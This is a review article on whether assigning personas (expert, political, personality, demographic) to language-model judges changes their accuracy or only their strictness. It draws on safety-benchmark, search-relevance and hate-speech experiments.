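# Does Assigning Personas to Language Model Evaluators Improve or Distort Their Judgments?

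## What is a persona-prompted judge, and what would count as better judgment?

Language models now do much of the grading that people used to do. Developers use them to score essays and chatbot answers, decide whether a reply is harmful, pick the better of two summaries, and label data for training other models. A model used this way is called a judge, and the people who score the same material are called raters. Judges are cheap, and their scores track human preference fairly well on average. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) describes them as having replaced raters in much of model evaluation.

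Some developers also add a persona prompt, an instruction specifying who the judge is or whose viewpoint it should take, such as an expert, a strict marker, a conservative or a Black woman. Whether this improves the verdicts depends largely on what "improves" means, and researchers do not all define it the same way. Most of the controlled tests used open-weight models or models older than the current best, so a result for one judge may not carry over to another.

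### How a judge works

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the whole procedure in one line:

E ← P(x ⊕ C)

Here x is the text to evaluate, C is the rest of the prompt, ⊕ joins the two, P is the language model and E is the verdict. C usually contains the task and a rubric that defines each score. The verdict can be a score, a yes or no, or a choice between two or more texts. These formats are not interchangeable. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare pairs of good answers and also score each answer alone. The judges kept picking winners in the pairs, though their scores for the two answers differed on average by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of ten.

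A persona goes into C. Here is a short made-up prompt without one:

```
Rate how offensive this comment is, from 1 (harmless)
to 5 (extremely offensive). Reply with one number.

Comment: {comment}
```

And with one:

```
You are a woman in her sixties.

Rate how offensive this comment is, from 1 (harmless)
to 5 (extremely offensive). Reply with one number.

Comment: {comment}
```

The unconditioned judge is the model that receives the shorter prompt. The persona line can take other forms. *Whose Personae?* (2025), a review of persona experiments, found personas written as first-person statements ("I am"), second-person instructions ("You are") and rows of survey answers pasted in as data.

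Before a model prints a rating such as "3", it assigns a probability to every possible answer, and two judges that both print "3" may differ widely in how much probability they put on 2 or 5. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) use these probabilities in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*. They end the prompt where the next word must be one of five option letters, read off the model's probability for each letter, and rescale the five to sum to one. The result is a label distribution for the judge, which they can compare with the share of raters who chose each point on the scale.

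### Five kinds of persona, and why people use them

A role persona names a job or a manner of judging. Examples include the "senior AI safety evaluator" in one of the prompts tested in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) and the strict and lenient markers in *SLMJury* (2026). *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (Mohtadi and Mackenzie, 2026), in which judges graded search results, included a role that was deliberately unrelated to the query, such as a designer of nightclub interiors for a question about school testing.

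Personality personas describe a temperament. *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) wrote a high and a low version of each Big Five trait (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Political personas give the judge an ideology, sometimes without naming it. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues, 2025) started with 200,000 synthetic descriptions of people, had models answer a political questionnaire in each persona, and kept the descriptions whose answers were at the extremes.

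A demographic persona specifies one or more attributes, such as gender, age, race or education, while an individual profile describes a particular person. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) uses individual profiles drawn from data sets like PRISM, in which 1,500 people from 75 countries described themselves and gave feedback on chatbot conversations.

Older classifications are coarser. *From Persona to Personalization* (2024), a survey of role-playing models, groups mathematicians, baseball enthusiasts and personality types together as "demographic", and *Personalization of Large Language Models* (2024) repeats its three-way division into demographic, character and individualized personas. For judges, the demographic category combines personas that need different evidence, though it may be fine for chatbots. An answer key can test whether "you are a mathematician"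 makes a judge more skilled, but only Black women's own answers can test whether "you are a Black woman" makes it answer as they would.

The reasons for using personas vary just as much. One is the hope of better accuracy, since an expert or a skeptic might catch errors that a generic judge misses. Another is to get a wider range of viewpoints. *Beyond a Single Judge* (2026), which builds a persona panel to evaluate user interfaces, criticizes earlier work for seeking diversity by repeatedly sampling one implicit viewpoint. However, a panel whose members make the same mistakes still has fewer effective votes than members. A third reason is representation on subjective questions. Occhipinti and colleagues argue that when raters disagree about what is offensive, it matters whose judgments the judge reproduces. A fourth is cost. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes persona prompting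 as a cheap source of synthetic ratings when ratings from the right people are scarce, but warns that these may be systematically biased.

Mohtadi and Mackenzie treat personas more modestly, as a stress test to find which evaluation results depend on who is supposed to be judging. A persona can be useful for this without improving the judgments.

### Four targets for a verdict

Some judgments can be checked against a correct answer. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) pairs a sound response with one containing a planted flaw, such as an invented fact or a missing qualification, so the correct choice is known. But a judge's overall accuracy can hide weakness on a particular kind of flaw. On a hard subset of these pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose correctly 89.7% of the time overall, compared with 80.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but on missing qualifications Sonnet scored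 59.2%, 11.3 points below Haiku.

For other questions, researchers use the average rater, meaning the mean score or the majority vote. Bellibatlu and colleagues did this for preferences between chatbot answers, keeping only pairs with at least two votes and a clear majority. An answer treated as correct can also be a human opinion. In search evaluation, the "true" relevance of a page is usually a trained rater's grade, and trained raters disagree with one another.

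An average can also hide the disagreement that a demographic persona is supposed to capture. In an example from Occhipinti and colleagues, four men and four women rated the same angry comment on a five-point scale of offensiveness. The men gave it 2, 2, 3 and 3, and the women gave it 1, 1, 3 and 5, so both groups averaged 2.5. A judge that matches only that average doesn't reproduce either group's ratings. The target here has to be the group's label distribution, and group fidelity is how close the judge's distribution is to it.

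The last possible target is one person's own rating. Dong and colleagues asked models which of two responses a particular person would prefer and checked the answer against what that person had said. They call the person's own statement first-person evidence, as opposed to the third-person guess of an outsider who has only read the profile.

One persona can do well on one of these targets and badly on the rest. Suppose that, with the made-up prompt above, the unconditioned judge gives a comment a 3 and the persona-prompted judge gives it a 4. Under the site's written policy, the comment is a 3. The average across all raters is 2.8. Ten women in their sixties also rated it, and one of them, Ruth, gave it a 2.

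| Target | Human or official answer | Miss without persona (score 3) | Miss with persona (score 4) | Effect of persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer under the policy | 3 | 0 | 1 | worse |
| Average rater | 2.8 | 0.2 | 1.2 | worse |
| Women in their sixties | one 2, two 3s, five 4s, two 5s | 1.0 | 0.6 | better |
| Ruth | 2 | 1 | 2 | worse |

For the group, the miss is the average number of scale points between the verdict and each woman's rating. The persona brought the judge closer, on average, to women in their sixties but further from Ruth, who is one of them. Readers of a paper that reported only one of these results would conclude that the persona works or that it doesn't, depending on which result it reported.

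### Measuring agreement

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the target. It is easy to interpret, but a judge can score well without evaluating the comments. If 90% of comments are harmless, a judge that answers "harmless" every time is 90% accurate.

Cohen's kappa deals with this by discounting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement to expect from how often each side uses each label. Say a judge and a rater each call 90% of comments harmless, and they agree on 91% of them. Chance would already give 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Kappa is then 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5, which looks a good deal less impressive than 91%. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

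Plain kappa counts every disagreement equally, which is wrong for a graded scale. Quadratic-weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its distance, so on a scale from 0 to 3, a three-point disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-point disagreement. The two forms can give very different scores. In one of the tests by Chen and colleagues, DeepSeek-v3 without a persona reached a plain kappa of 0.275 against human relevance grades and a weighted kappa of 0.478 on the same verdicts, which suggests that many of its disagreements were small.

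Rank correlation measures only how closely two sets of scores agree on the order of items. Spearman's correlation is calculated from the ranks. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that both sets order the same way minus the share they order oppositely. When Zhang ranked six models by safety under twelve different judge prompts, the average tau between rankings was 0.89. Six models make fifteen pairs, so changing the prompt reversed slightly less than one pair on average.

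A judge that marks every text exactly one point too low has a perfect rank correlation with the targets, but a root mean squared error of one point. This error is the square root of the average squared gap between verdict and target, expressed in points on the scale. Squaring gives large misses more weight, so errors of 0, 0, 0 and 2 produce the same result, 1, as four errors of 1. Each measure misses some kinds of error, so it is sensible to report several, as *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) does with accuracy, kappa and Spearman's correlation. Comparing whole label distributions requires a different measure, usually the earth mover's distance.

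### What a fair comparison looks like

The quantity of interest is the conditioning effect, which is the change in how closely the judge's ratings match human ratings when a researcher adds a persona and holds everything else fixed.

conditioning effect = match(judge with persona, target) − match(same judge without persona, same target)

Judgments being compared have to be scored against the same target. Occhipinti and colleagues score both predictions for a text against the same group's ratings of that text, and they use one prompt template for both. Mohtadi and Mackenzie take similar care, keeping a standard relevance prompt word for word, putting "You are acting as" and the persona in front of it, and reusing the same short summary of each document throughout.

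A persona's effect is easy to confuse with the effect of other instructions in the prompt. Chen and colleagues sensibly represent "no persona" by an empty line, but one of their two task templates already calls the model an expert. In that half of the experiment, the baseline has a role persona, and the other conditions add a personality to it. Persona text can also change the rubric. The lenient marker in *SLMJury* is told to give partial credit and forgive errors, so if the judge then accepts more wrong answers, those instructions rather than the identity may be mostly responsible.

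Even a clean one-line change needs a further control, because judges also react to wording unrelated to identity. In Zhang's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged responses to 400 requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, under six prompts with an expert persona and six without. Two of the no-persona prompts gave very different harmful rates for DeepSeek V3's responses: 20.3% when the judge was asked to "assess" them with a rubric, and 37.5% when it was asked to "determine" whether they were harmful. Across all prompts and models, the expert persona made a difference of 1.5 points on average (11.4% harmful with it, 12.9% without), while rewording within a single condition moved a model's rate by up to 10.8 points on average. This comparison slightly understates the persona's relative effect, because a largest gap is nearly always bigger than a difference between averages. Still, a study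 with only one prompt of each kind could have found the expert persona stricter or more lenient, depending on the wording. Zhang also had no human labels, so the experiment can't show which of the twelve prompts was accurate.

Bellibatlu and colleagues measured the effect of wording alone in 25 judges without personas. Each judge evaluated an item under two equivalent instructions and received each instruction twice. The effect of rewording is the judge's agreement between repeats of the same instruction minus its agreement across the two wordings. Among judges consistent enough for this effect to be measured, rewording lowered agreement by about 18 percentage points when the task was to rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, and by 3 to 6 points on the three tasks with two possible answers. Persona studies rely heavily on rating scales, where wording has the largest effect. A persona effect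 on such a scale means little unless it is larger than the effect of a few neutral rewordings.

Repeated runs also matter, because a judge's verdict can change without a change in persona. Yagubyan gave GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini the same 29 comparisons fifty times each, and on average 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict. Some of that variation came from shuffling which answer appeared first, and the answers were deliberately close in quality, so verdicts would probably flip less on easier comparisons. But if a study runs each prompt only once with a persona and once without, all such flips will be mistaken for effects of the persona. On average, a majority vote needed eleven repeats to match the fifty-run verdict 95% of the time.

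## Does telling a judge that it is an expert make it more accurate?

Developers have some reason to expect that telling a judge it is an expert will make it more accurate. Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) note in *Playing Pretend* that Google's Vertex AI guide advises users to assign the model a role, and that Anthropic's documentation includes the template "You are an expert AI tax analyst". The idea is that experts approach questions in ways more likely to produce the right answer, so a model imitating an expert should be right more often.

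Most of the evidence suggests that telling a judge it is an expert does not reliably make it more accurate. In a controlled test on a safety benchmark, an expert persona changed verdicts much less than neutral rewording did. In a large test with human grades, expert personas raised some judges' agreement with those grades and lowered that of others. A persona seems mainly to change how strict the judge is.

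### An expert persona in a safety benchmark

Zhang's twelve judge prompts differed in procedure as well as persona. In half, the judge split a response into claims and checked each one, and in the other half it made a single overall assessment against a rubric. Zhang wrote three wordings for each combination of persona and procedure, and defined harm in all of them as specific, actionable information that enables the requested behavior. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, applied every prompt to responses from six models, including Sonnet itself.

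The expert persona made verdicts slightly more lenient (11.4% harmful, against 12.9% without it). Almost all of this difference came from the claim-by-claim prompts, where the persona lowered the average rate from 12.1% to 9.3%. For the overall assessment, the rate was 13.5% with the persona and 13.7% without it, so removing the persona from that format would make little difference.

The wording of the prompt mattered far more, even among prompts with expert personas. In the three claim-by-claim prompts that had one, Sonnet rated 15.3% of DeepSeek V3's responses harmful as a "senior AI safety evaluator", 13.3% as an "expert in AI safety assessment" and 33.3% as a "seasoned content safety specialist". This spread of 20.1 points (calculated before rounding) was the largest that rewording alone produced for any model. The job title is unlikely to be the main cause, because the third wording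 was the strictest for DeepSeek's responses in all four combinations, including the two with no persona.

Most of the disagreement was about copyright. Across the twelve prompts, the harmful rate for copyright requests varied by 39.6 points, compared with at most 5.4 points in each of the other six categories. Whether a close paraphrase of a protected text counts as harmful depends on the threshold used, and the prompts seem to have changed that threshold. The variation was large enough to affect comparisons between models of similar safety. When Zhang repeatedly resampled the 400 requests, at least two prompts ranked GLM-5 and Sonnet in opposite orders in 83.6% of the resamples.

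We can't tell from these results which prompt was more accurate, because Zhang had no human labels. The expert judge would be closer to the correct rate if human raters called 10% of the responses harmful, but the neutral judge would be closer if they called 15% harmful. Even a judge that matched the human rate exactly could have flagged the wrong responses. The yes-or-no format may also hide part of the persona's effect because, as Bellibatlu and colleagues point out, a judge whose yes becomes less confident still looks consistent.

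### Experts and non-experts grading search results

Mohtadi and colleagues did have human grades. Their judges graded search results from two collections belonging to TREC, the US standards agency's long-running series of search evaluations. The 2020 collection has 54 mostly short, factual queries, and the 2024 collection has 86 longer and more open-ended ones. The judges took on five roles:

- someone with an interest in the query
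- an expert in its field
- someone whose background has nothing to do with it
- a checker of evidence
- a professional search-quality rater

The researchers described the interested person, the expert and the unrelated person both in short biographies and in lists of skills, so each judge received eight persona prompts in addition to the standard one.

For each query, weighted kappa measured the agreement between the judge's grades and the raters' grades. A persona won the query if the judge's kappa was higher with the persona than with the standard prompt. Ties don't count as wins, so a win rate slightly below 50% doesn't necessarily mean that the persona reduced agreement, and the average change in kappa is a useful second measure.

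GPT-4o got worse under every role in both collections. Its personas beat the standard prompt on between 20% and 37% of the 2020 queries and between 13% and 26% of the 2024 queries. Llama-3.1-8B did much worse on the 2020 queries, where no persona beat the standard prompt on more than 9.3% of queries and the average kappa fell by 0.10 to 0.16. By contrast, seven of Qwen2.5-72B's eight personas beat the standard prompt more often than not on the 2020 queries. Its best result, 74.1% of queries, came from deliberately unrelated skill lists, such as vendor negotiation and inventory forecasting for a question about school testing. Its worst result, 29.6%, came from the professional search-quality rater, the persona closest to the actual job.

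The table shows the average change in kappa for the two roles that differ most in expertise, using the skill-list personas.

| Judge | Field expert, 2020 | Unrelated person, 2020 | Field expert, 2024 | Unrelated person, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.043 | −0.049 | −0.091 | −0.095 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.012 | −0.005 | +0.004 | −0.006 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.037 | +0.017 | +0.005 | −0.006 |
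| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.163 | −0.140 | −0.073 | −0.061 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +0.010 | +0.039 | −0.007 | −0.002 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.051 | −0.193 | −0.045 | −0.173 |

The Qwen2.5-72B result is not good evidence that irrelevant personas help. Eight personas, six judges and two collections make 96 comparisons, so a few personas will appear to help by luck, and on the 2024 queries the same unrelated skill lists made almost no difference to this judge. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that personas work by supplying expertise. If they did, the field expert should clearly beat the unrelated person. Across both the biographies and the skill lists, the field expert scored higher in 16 of 24 comparisons, but never by more than 0.02 except with Qwen2.5-7B. The gap was large for that judge because the unrelated personas made it much less accurate.

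The judges read document summaries that were only about 80 tokens long. They gave an expert little chance to use its expertise and contained hardly any evidence for the evidence checker to assess.

Personas affected the rankings of search systems less than they affected individual grades. Mohtadi and colleagues scored each system by NDCG@10, which is higher when highly graded pages appear near the top of the first ten results, and compared the resulting order with the order from the raters' grades. For the four larger judges (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B), Kendall's tau between the two orders stayed between 0.857 and 0.958 under every persona. A stricter judge lowers the scores of good and bad systems alike, so their order mostly stays the same. With one unrelated persona on the 2024 queries, GPT-4o's agreement with the raters' grades fell by 0.081, but its tau rose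 from 0.903 to 0.944.

For Llama-3.1-8B, however, tau on the 2020 queries fell from 0.902 to as low as 0.627, and one system moved 32 places. A uniform change in strictness could not reorder the systems this way. Even with larger judges, agreement about the top few systems varied considerably between personas, which matters to anyone using the judge to choose the best system.

### Expert personas on factual questions

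Tests with answer keys show more directly whether a persona helps a model use its knowledge. Basil and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 198 PhD-level science questions from the GPQA Diamond benchmark and 300 engineering, law and chemistry questions from MMLU-Pro. They ran every question 25 times under each prompt.

On GPQA Diamond, no expert persona significantly improved any model. The only significant gain, 9.8 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, came from the persona of a young child who "sometimes mixes things up". On MMLU-Pro, expert personas significantly improved only one of the six models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which made modest gains with all five (8.9 points with the engineer). The baseline system prompt already called the model "a very intelligent assistant", which may have reduced the benefit of adding an expert persona.

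Personas with little knowledge had a clearer effect. On GPQA Diamond, o4-mini did worse as a layperson, a young child and a toddler. This asymmetry makes sense because a model can answer as if it knew less than it does, but calling it an expert doesn't give it new knowledge.

Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) reported somewhat more positive results in *Principled Personas*. They tested nine open-weight models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Depending on the model and the type of expert, the persona helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of tasks. Generic personas, such as "an expert in biology", did not significantly improve performance on average, but personas tailored to each question did, especially narrow ones. However, another model wrote the tailored personas after reading the question,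 so some of the gain may come from hints about the problem. For example, the persona of an expert in "properties of the ceiling function" reveals what the problem is about.

The same study found that irrelevant details can lower accuracy. The researchers gave models one of twelve names or one of six favorite colors, and the worst name or color lowered accuracy significantly on 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model and the detail. The largest drop was almost 30 points. These figures exaggerate the usual effect because they come from the worst name or color, but names and colors also lowered accuracy on average.

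*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, by Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), reports larger losses. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a minimal expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. The researchers suggest that the persona shifts the model toward following instructions and away from recalling facts, but they didn't test this directly. Some of the loss may come from answers in the wrong form. With a matching expert persona, Llama-3.1-8B's score on social science questions fell from 77.3% to 21.8%. A model that had only become worse at recall could still get about 25% by guessing on four-option questions, so Llama was probably failing to answer in the expected form.

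The "alignment" half of their title refers partly to safety. A "safety monitor" persona raised the refusal rate on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, from 53.2% to 70.9%. That is useful if the model was refusing too little, but a model that refused everything would score 100%. The other gains were in qualities such as writing style and format, which a language model scored. All the models in their main comparison had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the effects may not be the same size in larger models.

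Results on cultural knowledge are just as mixed. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, a 2026 study, compared ten personas with no persona. It found a gain of 1.6 points for GPT-4o mini and a loss of roughly five to six points for AfriqueQwen 14B.

### From answering to judging

None of these studies tested expert personas on a judge, and their results probably apply to some judging tasks better than others. Without a reference answer, a judge needs the same knowledge to check a claim about chemistry as a model needs to take a chemistry test, so a persona that impairs recall should also impair the judge's verdict. When the prompt supplies the correct answer or a detailed rubric, the judge mainly has to compare texts, so losses on MMLU are a weaker guide to its accuracy.

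The benefits of assigning a role are harder to transfer from one model to another. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) took real requests in which users had assigned the model a role and compared answers with and without it, using models that included several from 2026. The role raised scores for expert depth by 19.3 points for Qwen3.5-397B, 10.5 for Gemini 3 Flash and 7.7 for GPT-5.4, but made no real difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It is unclear whether the role made answers more correct, because the measured effect changed sign when a different model did the scoring.

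Depth is valuable in a long answer, but a judge often returns only a label and a short reason. An expert persona might make the reason sound more professional without improving the label. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) covered 38 expert roles and 1,140 questions. It found small overall differences and concluded that personas mostly change the style of a response.

Ji and colleagues also found that adding a role lowered strict compliance with explicit instructions in every model, by 17.0 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20.1 for GPT-5.4 and 29.3 for Gemini 3 Flash. This looks serious for judging, because a judge has to follow its rubric. But the instructions in this test were rules like avoiding commas or writing exactly eight sentences, and compliance fell less for rules about the outer format than for rules about content. Zhang's experiment is a partial check, because its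 judge was also Sonnet 4.6. Between 3.6% and 5.4% of verdicts were unreadable under each prompt, with no pattern by persona. So the expert persona didn't stop Sonnet from returning verdicts in the right format, though it may still have affected how closely Sonnet followed the rubric.

A persona can also make a model refuse to answer. When Basil and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash an expert persona from the wrong field, it refused in an average of 10.56 out of 25 trials per question, usually citing a lack of expertise. *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026) found a similar effect in programming, where one persona cut Claude Opus's correctness from 0.92 to 0.67, largely through disclaimers and refusals in character, while GPT-5.5's fell only from 0.97 to 0.95. No persona improved either model, but their high baselines left little room for improvement. If a judge refuses mainly on difficult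 items, excluding its refusals will make it look more accurate than it is.

### Strictness or knowledge?

Signal detection theory can separate a judge's strictness from its ability to tell items apart. Take a judge that flags harmful responses. Its hit rate H is the share of harmful responses that it flags, and its false-alarm rate F is the share of harmless responses that it flags. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

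d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, with 50% at zero. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the judge distinguishes harmful from harmless responses. The criterion, c, is the threshold for flagging, and a lower value means the judge flags more readily.

Suppose a judge flags 80% of harmful responses and 20% of harmless ones, so its d′ is about 1.7 and its c is 0. If a persona lowers c to −0.5 without changing d′, the judge will flag 91% of harmful responses and 37% of harmless ones. Its accuracy will rise from 80% to 88% on a data set where 90% of the responses are harmful, but fall from 80% to 66% on one where only 10% are. Researchers using the first data set would report that the persona helps, and researchers using the second would report that it hurts, even though the judge's ability to tell harmful responses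 from harmless ones has not changed.

This could account for much of the conflict between results. It fits the fact that Zhang's disagreements were concentrated in copyright, and that search systems' scores shifted together under the larger judges. It also fits the result in *SLMJury*, where the strict marker persona lowered Phi-4-mini's result by almost 12 points because it led the model to reject correct answers. And it explains how an unrelated persona could help Qwen2.5-72B. If the standard prompt made the judge too generous or too harsh, anything that moved its threshold in the right direction would bring its scores closer to the raters'.

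Two studies provide more direct evidence, though neither tested expert personas. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether an AI had written a text, under prompts designed to push them toward one answer. In the 14 comparisons where the models weren't already giving nearly the same answer every time, the prompts reliably shifted the criterion (how readily a model says a text is AI-written) in all 14, but sensitivity (how well it tells AI-written texts from others) in only 3. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026), models including GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 labeled test questions by difficulty while imagining a student of a given ability. Imagining a weak student made most models better at labeling hard questions and worse at labeling easy ones. GPT-4.1's F1 score on hard questions, which combines the share of hard questions it found with how often it was right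 when it called a question hard, rose from 0.189 to 0.575. This would be expected if the persona simply made the model call more questions hard. Overall, the personas' effects were mixed and mostly small.

However, strictness doesn't explain why Llama-3.1-8B scrambled the order of search systems, or why unrelated personas hurt Qwen2.5-7B so much more than field experts did. In small judges, a persona seems to damage the judgment itself. Strictness also can't explain the small gains from question-specific experts in the tests by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, because a threshold can't produce such gains on questions with a single correct answer.

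Neither Zhang nor Mohtadi and colleagues measured sensitivity and criterion separately, and Zhang had no human labels with which to do so. The search experiment has the necessary grades. Using them to separate relevant pages from irrelevant ones would show whether Qwen2.5-72B got better at telling them apart or only moved its threshold. None of these experiments compares a 2026 model given an expert persona with human labels.

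A persona such as "You are a seasoned content safety specialist" is a clumsy way to fix a judge's threshold, because it doesn't state what should count as harmful. A developer who wants close paraphrases of copyrighted text to count can write that in the rubric, then check the judge's hits and false alarms on a labeled sample.

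## Do political identities, personalities and points of view bias the verdict?

Expert personas seem mainly to change how strict a judge is. Political personas do this too, but in larger models the strictness depends partly on whether a comment attacks the persona's own side. Most of this doesn't show up in overall accuracy, so a study that reports only accuracy will probably conclude that political personas are harmless. The evidence on personality is weaker, and the best-known result on point of view doesn't involve a persona.

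### Similar accuracy, different flags

Civelli and colleagues chose their extreme personas with the Political Compass Test, whose 62 statements place the respondent on two axes, one from economic left to right and one from libertarian to authoritarian. For each of six open-weight models, the researchers picked the 100 most extreme and consistent personas from each of the four corners. They also selected 200 personas from each end of the economic axis. The models then judged whether comments or memes were hateful, first without a persona and then with each selected one.

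On 10,000 text comments, personas hardly changed accuracy. Averaged over the four corners, it rose from 80.8% to 81.3% for Qwen2.5-32B, from 78.0% to 78.3% for Llama-3.1-70B and from 77.4% to 78.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. On 458 memes, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 63.8% to 57.3%, although the researchers describe the changes on memes as negligible too. With a persona, this model flagged only 3% to 6% of the memes and missed more than 90% of the hateful ones.

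The share of comments a judge flagged depended more clearly on the persona's politics. Llama-3.1-70B flagged 31.5% of comments under authoritarian-right personas and 36.7% under libertarian-left ones. Libertarian-left personas had the highest flagging rate in five of the six models, though the differences were usually only a few percentage points.

Political personas can change which comments Llama-3.1-70B flags with little change in its accuracy. The published rates imply that about 2,180 of the 10,000 comments were hateful. The average authoritarian-right persona flagged about 3,150 comments, 1,610 of them correctly, while the average libertarian-left persona flagged about 3,670, 1,820 of them correctly. The libertarian-left persona therefore caught roughly 210 more hateful comments but wrongly flagged roughly 310 more harmless ones. These differences nearly cancel out in the accuracy score,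 which was 77.9% for the libertarian-left persona and 78.9% for the authoritarian-right one, even though about 500 comments would have been treated differently.

Sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c), calculated from the same averages, suggest that most of this difference is in how strict the judges were. From the authoritarian-right to the libertarian-left corner, d′ barely changed for Llama-3.1-8B (1.41 to 1.42) or Qwen2.5-32B (1.62 to 1.69), while c fell by 0.09 and 0.14. For Llama-3.1-70B, c fell by 0.24, but d′ also rose from 1.49 to 1.69. The libertarian-left personas made this judge somewhat better at telling hateful comments from harmless ones, but its accuracy was lower because it flagged more of the harmless comments, which made up most of the data.

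### Do personas with the same politics agree?

Any two persona descriptions will produce some different verdicts, just as two neutral wordings will. To find out how much of the difference was political, Civelli and colleagues calculated Cohen's kappa between pairs of personas and compared pairs from the same corner with pairs from different corners. The same-corner pairs work as a control because their descriptions differ but their politics are similar.

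The researchers repeated this on 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups such as liberals or Republicans. The table gives the average kappas for the three text models.

| Judge | General hate speech, same corner | General hate speech, different corners | Political attacks, same corner | Political attacks, different corners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.836 | 0.826 | 0.654 | 0.562 |
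| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.856 | 0.828 | 0.639 | 0.517 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.878 | 0.840 | 0.583 | 0.414 |

On general hate speech, politics accounts for little of the disagreement between personas. Llama-3.1-70B had the largest gap between allies and opponents, with kappa 0.122 below perfect agreement for personas in the same political corner and 0.160 below for those in different corners. About three-quarters of the disagreement between opponents was therefore also present between allies. The gaps were several times larger on political attacks, though allies also disagreed a lot.

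Every gap was statistically significant, but with 79,800 pairs from 400 personas, even a trivial gap would be. The size of the gap relative to the spread of the kappas is more informative. On general hate speech it was 0.16 standard deviations for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.63 for Llama-3.1-70B, and on political attacks it was 0.56 and 0.90. This suggests that ideology matters more in larger models, but the comparison covers only two sizes from one family, and each model judged with its own set of personas.

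Ideology alone may not explain the gaps. The descriptions were not written to differ only in politics, so personas from opposite corners may also differ in occupation or interests, and either could affect the verdicts.

### Attacks on the persona's own side

The judges' verdicts on the political posts show a bias that their accuracy on general hate speech could not reveal. Human annotators labeled all 688 posts hateful, so a perfect judge would flag every one. The table shows how many percentage points more often each judge flagged the posts under left-wing personas than under right-wing ones. A negative number means the judge flagged posts more often under right-wing personas.

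| Group attacked | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | +18.5 | +16.7 | +18.6 |
| Communists | +22.0 | +12.1 | +13.8 |
| Democrats | +13.3 | +5.4 | +15.9 |
| Left-wingers | +18.5 | +13.3 | +19.8 |
| Right-wingers | +14.1 | −6.3 | −12.8 |
| Republicans | +10.6 | −6.3 | −12.5 |
| Conservatives | +14.2 | −7.5 | −7.7 |

Llama-3.1-8B flagged more under left-wing personas, whoever the target was. The two larger models flagged more attacks on a political side when the persona belonged to that side. For example, Llama-3.1-70B flagged 41.4% of attacks on left-wingers under right-wing personas and 61.2% under left-wing personas. It flagged 75.9% of attacks on right-wingers under right-wing personas and 63.1% under left-wing personas.

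Averaging can hide a bias like this. If a data set had equal numbers of attacks on left-wingers and right-wingers, Llama-3.1-70B would flag about 62% of them under left-wing personas and 59% under right-wing ones. A developer who looked only at these overall rates would see a difference of about three points and miss gaps of 20 and 13 points in opposite directions.

The experiment has no harmless political posts, so it can't show whether the personas also differ in how often they wrongly flag ordinary criticism. It also has no verdicts from real left-wingers and right-wingers, who may well be more sensitive to attacks on their own side. If so, the personas would be imitating a real tendency, but a platform that wants one standard for all its users would still have a reason to avoid using them as judges.

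### Why an earlier study found almost no effect

A few months earlier, three of the same researchers had reached a much more reassuring conclusion, that political position had minimal impact on hate-speech detection. In *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection*, Civelli, Bernardelle and Demartini (2025) tested IDEFICS-3, a model with about 8 billion parameters that reads images and text. Sixty personas, fifteen from each corner, judged 1,000 memes and 1,000 tweets. Average kappa on the memes was 0.863 within corners and 0.851 between them, and on the tweets 0.817 and 0.806.

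The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. When the later study tested IDEFICS-3 on memes, average kappa was 0.863 between personas in the same corner and 0.843 between personas in different corners, almost the same result as in the earlier study. The small gap became statistically significant because the later study had far more pairs of personas. Its stronger evidence of bias came from larger models and from posts about politics, neither of which the earlier study included.

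The earlier study also measured bias by agreement. Kappa measures how much two personas agree, but not which one flags more posts or whose side the disputed posts attack. If IDEFICS-3 had protected each persona's own side, the average kappa would not have revealed it.

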